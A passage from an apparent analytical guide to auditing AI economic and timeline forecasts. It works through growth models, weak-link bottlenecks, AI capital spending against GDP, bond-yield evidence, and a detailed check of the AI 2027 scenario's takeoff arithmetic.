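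A version with finite productivity is a fairer test. If AI adds evenly to all the work people do, and σ is still 0.5, that work has to grow by only 43 percent to make the economy 25 percent larger. The US labour force is about 165 million, so this would take roughly 70 million AI workers of average productivity. Cunningham's thought experiment starts with 100 million of them in 2030. An economist who expects the 25 percent gain must think that AI workers will stay scarce or expensive, or that firms won't use most of them.

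Slow adoption could explain this if the potential gain is small enough. The table uses the potential gain at a σ of 0.5 with unlimited productivity. It shows how slowly the economy would have to close the gap for output to be only 25 percent higher by 2050, 20 years after the scenario's date.

| What AI can do | Potential gain in output | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All cognitive work, freed workers idle | 50% | 20 years |
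| All cognitive work, freed workers move | 125% | 62 years |
| All paid work | 200% | 104 years |

A lag of twenty years is reasonable for a major technology. Sixty years would be long, and a century seems implausible for AI that is as cheap and reliable as people from the start.

Regulation could have the same effect by reserving work for people. At a σ of 0.5, if freed workers stay idle and productivity is unlimited wherever AI is allowed, the law would have to keep AI out of 40 percent of cognitive work by value, or 70 percent of all paid work. Rules requiring a human doctor, teacher or lawyer might conceivably cover the 40 percent, but it is hard to think of rules that would cover the 70 percent and last until 2050. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay deployment, so an economist may well have had such rules in mind.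 An auditor should ask which jobs the economist expects those rules to protect.

### The case for explosive growth

Investors can buy more AI workers but not more people. Erdil and Besiroglu base three arguments for economic growth above 30 percent a year on this difference.

The main one is about increasing returns. Suppose AI can do all the work, and output depends on technology A and the stock of machines K, including the computers that AI workers run on:

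output = A × K^β

Even if research has diminishing returns, growth accelerates when r + β is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32 for the US economy. Capital earns roughly a third of income today, so β is about 0.33 and the sum is about 0.65. With AI workers, doubling all the machines should roughly double output, so β would be about 1 and the sum about 1.32. Growth would accelerate even if β were only 0.7, for example because land and other inputs in fixed supply earned 30 percent of income.

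Their argument about the digital workforce doesn't need any technological progress. If the hardware for an AI worker costs c dollars, and the economy invests a share s of its output, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when:

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c, the cost per AI worker, at about $15,000, from the price of computing and a guess at how much computation a brain does. At that cost the economy would have to invest 20 percent of output, which is a normal saving rate in Western countries, but at $100,000 it would have to invest about 75 percent. So a forecaster who expects human-level AI to stay expensive can reject this argument.

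Even a one-time gain in output could count as explosive growth if it came quickly enough. A tenfold rise over eight years averages 33 percent growth a year, even if output stops growing afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and a preference for goods and services produced by people. They think many of these objections lack numbers. For example, someone who says that energy will limit growth should calculate whether it limits growth to 3 percent or to 30 percent. They expect that regulation could prevent explosive growth only with lasting global coordination, which may be unachievable. That is a good reply for world output, but the regulation objection is stronger against a forecast for the US, since a government can keep AI out of its own hospitals and courts without other countries' agreement.

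They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against high confidence, partly because the argument relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. That caution seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who uses the same models to rule out explosive growth.

Weak links (slow tasks that hold up all the others) are a minor objection to this version of the argument, because it assumes AI that can replace human labour almost everywhere. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. The dispute is mostly about how long the period will last in which AI does most tasks but not all.

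### How research and investment reinforce each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much automation is enough for explosive growth. In the model, progress in one research field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

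A small invented example shows why an auditor can't test the loops one at a time. The table gives the percentage by which a 1% increase in each input raises each year's additions.

| One percent more of | Yearly improvement in software | Yearly additions to the stock of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Chips | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the chip loop 0.5, so neither reaches the threshold of 1 by itself. But software and chips accelerate together, because the product of the two cross-effects, 0.16, is greater than the product of the two shortfalls, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. For larger tables, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue, a standard measure of how strongly such a system amplifies itself, exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues use this condition to add economic loops to their model of AI research, though they expect those loops to be slower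 than the research loop.

The column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports calibrated results showing that if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent is enough for explosive growth and 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating one in ordinary production, because hardware research has had much weaker diminishing returns.

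In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all of software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. Output in the model goes to infinity within six years, which they call a singularity. Real output can't become infinite, but the result suggests that AI could greatly accelerate growth while people still do 95 percent of the tasks outside software research.

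These results assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so slow human tasks never cap output. According to the column, bottlenecks are important, a growing stock of AI workers would add less and less without this assumption, and an economy just above the threshold might take decades to show anything dramatic. A forecaster who assumes a lower elasticity can therefore, without contradiction, expect AI to automate 20 percent of tasks in every sector and growth to stay normal.

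History gives some reason to do so. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of US business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In the simplest model with an elasticity of 1, capital's share of income would have risen by a similar amount, but it rose only from 35 to 42 percent.

### Weak links and the speed of automation

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts most of the argument for acceleration but expects acceleration to take much longer. He notes that US growth has been about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines and computers. People with a desktop computer now have access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

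Spending on computers fits this account. Jones shows in a February 2026 talk that information technology's share of the economy's income is still only a few percent, because prices fell about as fast as use grew. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted much more of their spending to it.

Jones and Tonetti put weak links into a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. They run it with two different speeds of machine improvement:

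| | Machines improve as in US business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | above 6% a year by 2030 |
| Longer-run result | Income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend | Infinite income around 2060 |

The left-hand column shows surprisingly slow change, and it rests on weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period. They call this measurement "heroic". When they halve the resulting automation rate, their estimate of the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The qualitative point about weak links still holds, but 13 percent is not a precise forecast.

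The two models differ in how fast machines improve as well as in the elasticity. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, machines improve at the pace of recent AI trends, which is much faster than the historical pace in US business, so the contrast between six years and many decades can't be attributed to weak links alone. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

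"Quickly enough" can be turned into a number with the ceiling from the bottleneck calculations, in which AI labour is unlimited and people concentrate on the tasks left to them. If nothing else raises output, the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink at a particular rate to produce a given rate of growth:

| Annual growth in output | Time for the human-only share to halve, σ = 0.3 | Time for it to halve, σ = 0.5 |
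|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 29 years | 40 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 30% | 4 years | 5 years |

So weak links and explosive growth are compatible. Someone who expects the human-only share to fall from 20 percent to 10 in four years, and to 5 in another four, should expect very fast growth even at Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity. A forecast of 3.5 percent growth because of weak links should come with the expectation that a few hard-to-automate tasks will occupy people for decades. Jones and Tonetti suggest tasks such as caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. But the rapid scenario includes a robot that can fix the plumbing in any home, and that robot could probably do the rewiring too.

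### Fast progress in tasks that are easy to check

AI could also improve very quickly at some things without raising output much. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the research loop runs only through the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms, not the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. An AI can propose a change to a training algorithm, run it and measure the result, so it gets clear feedback. The same is true of much of mathematics and programming. Feedback is less clear for work such as managing a hospital ward or negotiating a merger, and good data on how to do such work may be scarce.

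Suppose algorithmic efficiency starts growing twice as fast, but each 1% gain adds only a quarter as much to broad capabilities as before. Broad capabilities then improve at half their old rate, even though AI research has accelerated. This could happen if scaling alone made models better than people at optimising algorithms but not at practical work.

A narrow success might add little to GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, for example, unlimited productivity in everything software does today raises output by about 2 percent when σ is 0.5. The true gain could be much larger, since unlimited software would help automate other tasks, but that again depends on broad capabilities.

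This is probably the best way to reconcile a forecast of explosive AI research with one of ordinary growth, but the forecaster has to give up the claim that the AI can do most jobs. It also can't reconcile the survey's rapid scenario with ordinary growth, because that scenario includes customer service, film studios and home repairs. The separation between the two kinds of task may not last, because progress on checkable tasks could eventually spread to the others.

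### Gains that GDP misses

GDP measures production, not how well off people are. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), an account of Jones's essay, gives health as the main example. If AI-assisted research gave people several more decades of healthy life, that could matter more to them than any change in growth. GDP would include the sales of the new treatments and the output of people who worked longer, but not the value of the extra years.

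Free or very cheap services raise the same problem. If a chatbot gives someone advice that would have cost $200, they are better off, but the payment to the adviser disappears from GDP. Statisticians can adjust for falling prices and better quality, but they often can't observe either for a free service. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access, which suggests such benefits can be substantial.

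A forecaster can therefore expect AI to improve lives greatly while GDP grows modestly. But unmeasured gains explain only part of what the rapid scenario describes. Firms already sell most of the work that AI could take over in that scenario, and more of it would normally appear in GDP. Unmeasured gains are a much stronger defence for a forecast about medical advances or free personal assistants than for one about factories and construction.

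### What output data show so far

AI can also raise GDP before it makes anybody more productive, because building data centres is itself economic activity. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates this effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which add to another country's GDP, and finds that the construction boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The figure is 0.6 percent if it includes the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that AI investment boosted US demand in 2025 by more than it added to GDP growth.

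Neither of Furman's figures includes any productivity gain from AI. Furman thinks such a gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". An auditor should ask whether a near-term growth forecast is based on the effects of using AI or on companies' spending on it. The spending effect can reverse without any setback in capabilities. In Furman's model, an end to both booms would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the following year.

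Productivity statistics are hard to interpret for similar reasons. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that US labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity (TFP) grew by only 0.07 percent after the San Francisco Federal Reserve corrected it for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judge that AI's effect on productivity has been small, and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI.

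Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. AI use can therefore be widespread but very light, so an auditor shouldn't accept the share of firms using AI as evidence for the adoption step.

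Another survey, of nearly 750 executives, found gains that were largest in finance and high-skill services. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* attributes these gains to productivity measured in revenue. However, a firm can raise its revenue by taking customers from a rival, which does not increase GDP.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, cut employment by 0.7 percent and raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. These forecasts are consistent, since a 1.4 percent productivity gain with 0.7 percent fewer workers gives about 0.7 percent more output. US executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.7 percent a year, which is far above Acemoglu's estimate of at most 0.66 percent over a decade. However, the survey measures sales per employee, which can also rise because firms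 buy more equipment, while Acemoglu's estimate is for total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes that effect.

This evidence doesn't rule out explosive growth later, because the survey predates the models of 2026 and few firms had reorganised their work around AI. But it makes the timing of a forecast easier to question. Someone who predicts 10 percent growth in 2028 expects a much larger change than executives expected in their own firms over the same period, and should be able to name the tasks that AI will take over by then.

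## Checking whether the money and computing power add up

Anyone who predicts that a trend in computing power will continue is also predicting that somebody will pay for the chips. An auditor can test this by projecting the spending, dividing it by the GDP projected in the same forecast, and finding the year in which the share becomes impossibly large.

A few companies do most of the spending, so the data are fairly good. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, using company filings and management forecasts:

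| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billions | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure themselves, because no company had issued guidance for that year. The totals include spending outside the US and some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. They leave out xAI and several specialist data-centre firms, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Planned spending has also grown since. The 2026 figures for the first four companies in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to as much as $740 billion, compared with $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's data.

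### Finding the year of the collision

Spending equal to the whole of GDP is plainly impossible, but trouble would start much earlier. US private fixed investment, which includes all new housing, factories, equipment and software, is about 17.5 percent of GDP. To reach that level, AI spending would have to crowd out every other kind of investment. The time until spending reaches a limit is:

years = ln(limit / current share) / ln((1 + spending growth) / (1 + GDP growth))

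The table starts from the 2026 share of 2.4 percent. It uses two growth rates for spending: the doubling that was forecast for 2026 and the 44 percent rise estimated for 2027. For GDP growth, it uses the economists' median forecast of 2.5 percent and the 15 percent in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues.

| Annual growth in spending | Annual growth in GDP | Spending exceeds all private investment | Spending exceeds GDP |
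|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 2029 | 2032 |
| 100% | 15% | 2030 | 2033 |
| 44% | 2.5% | 2032 | 2037 |
| 44% | 15% | 2035 | 2043 |

These dates are slightly early because the calculation ignores inflation in the spending figures. Using world output, which is roughly four times as large, would make the date in the first row about two years later. If spending keeps doubling, even 15 percent economic growth delays the date by only a year.

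Few people in finance seem to expect spending to double every year after 2026. At that rate, the five companies alone would spend about $23 trillion by 2030. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI capital spending over five years.

Many forecasts give computing power rather than dollars, so the auditor first has to convert it to dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and the largest training runs cost about $500 million. If that growth continues and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the cost of the largest run will grow 3.8-fold a year. With GDP growth of 2.5 percent, a single run would cost 1 percent of US GDP by 2031, the ceiling Cotra assumed, and more than the entire US GDP by 2035.

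### Slowing AI or speeding up the economy

A forecaster can avoid the conflict by assuming that computing power grows more slowly. Once spending is a fixed share of GDP, computing power can grow only as fast as GDP rises and chips get cheaper. If chip prices keep falling at the same rate, computing power grows about 1.35-fold a year with GDP growth of 2.5 percent, and 1.5-fold with GDP growth of 15 percent. Both are far below fivefold, so keeping the old trend would require chip prices to fall much faster or the economy to grow several-fold a year.

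The ceiling depends partly on AI itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that the point where further scaling stops being worth the cost depends on the economic returns AI produces. So someone who expects AI to transform the economy shouldn't compare its costs with a GDP projection that leaves out AI's effect on growth. The economist Basil Halperin has a paper on this problem, *Running out of GDP*. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming and summarised the worry as productivity growing too slowly to support continued investment in AI research.

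AI companies could run out of money while AI spending is still a small share of GDP. Cunningham and colleagues report that these companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investment funds most of their spending. If investors become less willing to provide that money, growth in training compute could slow.

Wachter and Wachter ask how much growth would justify the spending, assuming that companies invest only what they expect to earn back. In their model, raising investment from $155 billion to $1,090 billion is justified if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. That adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or a little over one point a year. Scenarios with further jumps in productivity add as much as 58 points. A forecaster can therefore accept the 2027 spending estimate and still expect fairly ordinary growth. If the companies are overinvesting,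 the spending is little evidence of future growth.

The same figures can be used to estimate the number of AI workers, which most forecasts omit. At Erdil and Besiroglu's guess of $15,000 in hardware per worker, the estimated spending for 2027 would pay for about 73 million AI workers, not far below the 100 million that Cunningham imagines for 2030. At $100,000 per worker, it would pay for 11 million. Both numbers are upper limits on the workers that year's spending could provide, because much of the money goes on buildings and power and many of the chips will do other work.

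### How much a compute slowdown delays AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI milestones would arrive if computing power grew more slowly. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes half the time.

Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's research equation, with computing power for experiments as the only research input. More computing power therefore helps twice, by allowing larger training runs and by paying for the experiments that improve algorithms. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's computing power grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, which in this model implies:

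growth in time horizon = constant × growth in computing power

If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. For example, going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 160 working hours) takes 7.3 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, that would take a little over four years. With computing power growing half as fast, it would take eight and a half years.

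Whitfill and colleagues apply the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its computing costs, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, growth in computing power stays close to trend until about 2028 and then slows, so AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

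Whitfill and colleagues checked the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models in which the algorithms barely change with size. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If that levelling is real, the delays get longer, growing from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability. They don't consider two families decisive evidence.

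The most debatable assumption is that research labour doesn't matter. It rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, so a forecaster can't combine these delays with a prediction that AI systems doing research will rapidly improve algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers changes the result little. Halving the growth of computing power then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

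The calendar dates already look too late, because METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The rule holds only if the growth rate of computing power has also nearly doubled. If it hasn't, something else is speeding up progress, possibly AI's own contribution to research, and a compute slowdown would matter less than the model implies.

### Comparing a laboratory's claims with its orders

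OpenAI's projected slowdown begins around 2028, the year by which Altman expects an automated AI researcher. The timing seems odd because such a researcher should make computing power more valuable. But the projection is known only from a press report and is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's forecasts are inconsistent.

Better documents are available for Anthropic. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in the Import AI newsletter that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Amazon's disclosures, which Wachter and Wachter use to estimate Amazon's spending, include a commitment by Anthropic to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, with deliveries starting to build up in 2027.

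The order fits the claim, because it is very large and the chips start to arrive before the deadline. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic is planning around Clark's forecast. A company that expected only rapid growth in customers might place the same order, and we can't tell from the total how many chips Anthropic will use for research.

If the order had been small, there could have been several innocent reasons. Clark's forecast leaves a 40 percent chance of no such system by 2029, and Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips in that case. Lenders may insist on revenue that customers have already promised. A lab could also expect rivals to build equally good systems and drive prices down, so that even a great technical success would earn it little. Revenue also depends on how quickly other firms adopt the technology, and Clark's claim is only about its abilities. An auditor should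 also look for orders placed with other suppliers and remember that a founder's newsletter may not reflect the company's budget.

An auditor can compare growth claims with a company's own research in the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario. Amodei's claim is compatible with the model because he said "could", but an auditor would want to know how likely he thinks that scenario is.

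### The interest-rate test

Bond prices offer a way to compare a forecast with the beliefs of people who have money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected either explosive growth or human extinction, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be very high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract savings. The simplest version is:

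real interest rate = ρ + g / ψ

Here ρ is impatience, which includes the risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and ψ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1 percent and ψ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from many countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point. At that average, expected growth of 30 percent would raise real rates by nearly 15 points. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so a small movement in rates could have many other causes.

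They prefer bonds to technology shares because it is unclear which way shares should move. Faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. Extinction would make the shares worthless, and the winning lab might not be listed on a stock exchange.

In the original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

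Low interest rates are much better evidence against near-certain extinction or unlimited wealth than against a moderate probability of either. In the standard theory, a bond's price is its expected value to the holder. If there is a 10 percent chance that one of these outcomes makes the payment worthless, and nothing else changes, the price falls by only 10 percent. On a long bond, that changes the annual yield only slightly. The table starts from a real yield of 2 percent.

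| Chance that the payment becomes worthless | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |

Traders could therefore give explosive growth a 10 percent chance within 30 years, and the effect on bond yields would be hidden by everything else that moves them.

### Reasons rates might stay low anyway

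Chow and colleagues discuss several ways the link could fail. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution. Because of this effect, long-run growth of about 7 percent a year raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point in Wachter and Wachter's model. New goods could also keep extra money valuable to people who are already rich. And if people care only about their wealth relative to their neighbours', growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. The last two objections don't apply to extinction, which should raise rates in all of these cases.

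A more damaging objection is that the gains may go to a minority. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain that this can happen when AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets and the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

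Andrews and Farboodi also examined how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term US yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

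The simplest theory predicts the opposite response to news of faster AI progress. Taken literally, a standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Both seem strange responses to better AI. Maresca's mechanism is one alternative explanation. Rich households may also save their AI gains in safe bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right, but their results suggest that investors take AI seriously even though rates haven't jumped.

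Interest rates could also rise for reasons unrelated to explosive growth. The Reuters columnist describes a growing view that AI will push up real rates because companies are investing so much and productivity will improve. Heavy borrowing for data centres could raise rates even if the data centres turned out to be a mistake.

When a forecaster predicts explosive growth and long-term rates stay low, the most likely explanation is that the forecaster and bond traders disagree. Forecasters can contradict themselves about interest rates only if their forecast includes one, as it does when they assume that companies will borrow to build data centres. At a real rate of 2 percent, interest on the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027 would be about $22 billion a year. At 31 percent, the real rate that accompanies explosive growth in the simplest model, it would be about $340 billion.

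## A full audit of AI 2027 and its later revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding with AI in March 2027, uses that AI to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by December. The team also released its models, parameters and code, so an auditor can check AI 2027 more thoroughly than almost any other AI forecast. Unlike most forecasts, AI 2027 includes AI's effect on AI research, so an auditor also has to check whether it counts the same acceleration twice.

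### What AI 2027 predicts

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when the first "superhuman coder" will exist. An AI qualifies if a company can use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An auditor can take the task, the computing power, the speed and the number of workers from this definition.

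*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that this coder arrives in March 2027 and predicts what follows. It estimates how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress at each milestone and how long people would take to reach the next one without AI.

| Milestone | Speed-up of research | Human-only time to next milestone | Median date | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5-fold | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
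| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25-fold | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250-fold | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence: much better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000-fold | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

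The scenario's dates are earlier than the forecasters' medians. Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The dates and the medians are consistent, because 2027 was still one of the most likely single years, and a long tail of late dates makes the median later without changing the most likely year. Quoting March 2027 as the team's central forecast is therefore a mistake.

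### Turning human research years into calendar months

Kokotajlo and Lifland convert the human-only times into dates in three steps:

1. Estimate how long a fixed group of human researchers would need to cross the gap without more chips.
2. Estimate AI's speed-up at the start of the gap (m₁) and at the end (m₂).
3. Let the speed-up rise exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work gets done, and divide each piece of the work by the speed-up at that point.

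With fixed values for the inputs, this works out as:

calendar time = human-only time × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

| Gap | Human-only time | Formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 years | 4.8 months | 3.6 months |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 1.9 months | 1.9 months |

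The first published figure is lower partly because the team gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. The arithmetic is therefore sound, and 118 years of human research fit into about ten months.

The inputs are much weaker. To get the 25-fold speed-up, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine that everyone at the lab works 30 times as fast. Each person would then have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. They guess that this would cut progress per hour of work to 22 percent of its usual rate, leaving a 7-fold speed-up. They multiply that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then roughly halve the result because copies of one AI share blind spots. The evidence includes an informal poll of six AI safety researchers and a survey of eight people who had worked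 at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They rejected a 417-fold estimate from another method because it felt too high.

The 19-year figure depends on r, the returns to research. The team guessed that it would take ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, for AI to match a lab's median researcher, and five more for it to match the lab's best. Total research therefore grows by half in the second stage, or 0.58 doublings, while AI's speed-up of research grows about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If the second stage took ten years' worth of research instead of five, r would be 2.3, the next gap would need 60 human-only years instead of 19, and crossing it would take 11 months instead of less than four.

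Eth and Davidson put r for AI software between 0.5 and 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher value by arguing that better algorithms save computing power and can also produce abilities that older algorithms might never produce. That may be right, but nobody has measured how much this effect adds to r.

### Two sources of acceleration

The simpler of the two methods for forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. In March 2025 the best public model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take people 1.5 working months. Lifland set the requirement at ten working years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

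Each gave a 40 to 45 percent chance to a faster-than-exponential trend, in which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The table shows when the trend reaches each threshold, without accounting for AI's help with research.

| Trend | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | late 2028 | spring 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | August 2027 | spring 2028 |

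The model then speeds up algorithmic progress as AI takes over research. Lifland and Jurkovic treat these as two separate accelerations. In principle they are, and a forecaster can consistently believe in both. The first means that two-month tasks are only slightly harder than one-month tasks for an AI that can already plan and correct its own mistakes. The second means that better AI arrives sooner.

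The model may count the effect of AI assistance twice. Lifland and Jurkovic supported the faster-than-exponential trend partly by pointing out that the doubling time was seven months over 2019–2025 but only 3.5 months in 2024–2025, and AI assistance may have caused some of that change. The overlap was probably small, though. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster, and the model attributes half of all progress to algorithms, so AI could explain a speed-up of at most 15 percent, while the pace had doubled.

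### The dispute over the curve

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long critique of this model, objecting among other things to its curve. If the first doubling of task length takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The task length therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When a reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely year was still 2026.

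The critic also suspected double counting. On this curve, AI goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, even before the model adds any help from AI researchers. Chips, data and staff would hardly change in that time, so the critic asked what would cause the improvement. One commenter replied that an AI better than people at everything could match them on tasks of any length, given enough time. Another answered that this explains why the length might eventually become infinite, but not why that would happen within weeks. The second commenter seems right, because the team had given a reason for some acceleration but not for this particular curve.

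The critic was right about several other things:

| Criticism | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The 10 percent figure had no range of uncertainty | Lifland had added one in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader |
| A shrinking delay between training and release doesn't support a faster-than-exponential trend | The team withdrew the argument |
| A widely shared graph of the "prediction" didn't come from the model | The team apologised |
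| The second method's curve for a research benchmark never entered the simulation, which used dates set by hand | The team agreed that the benchmark step might be unnecessary |
| The model implied that AI had already sped up research far more than the team believed | The team later reported a bug in this part of the code |

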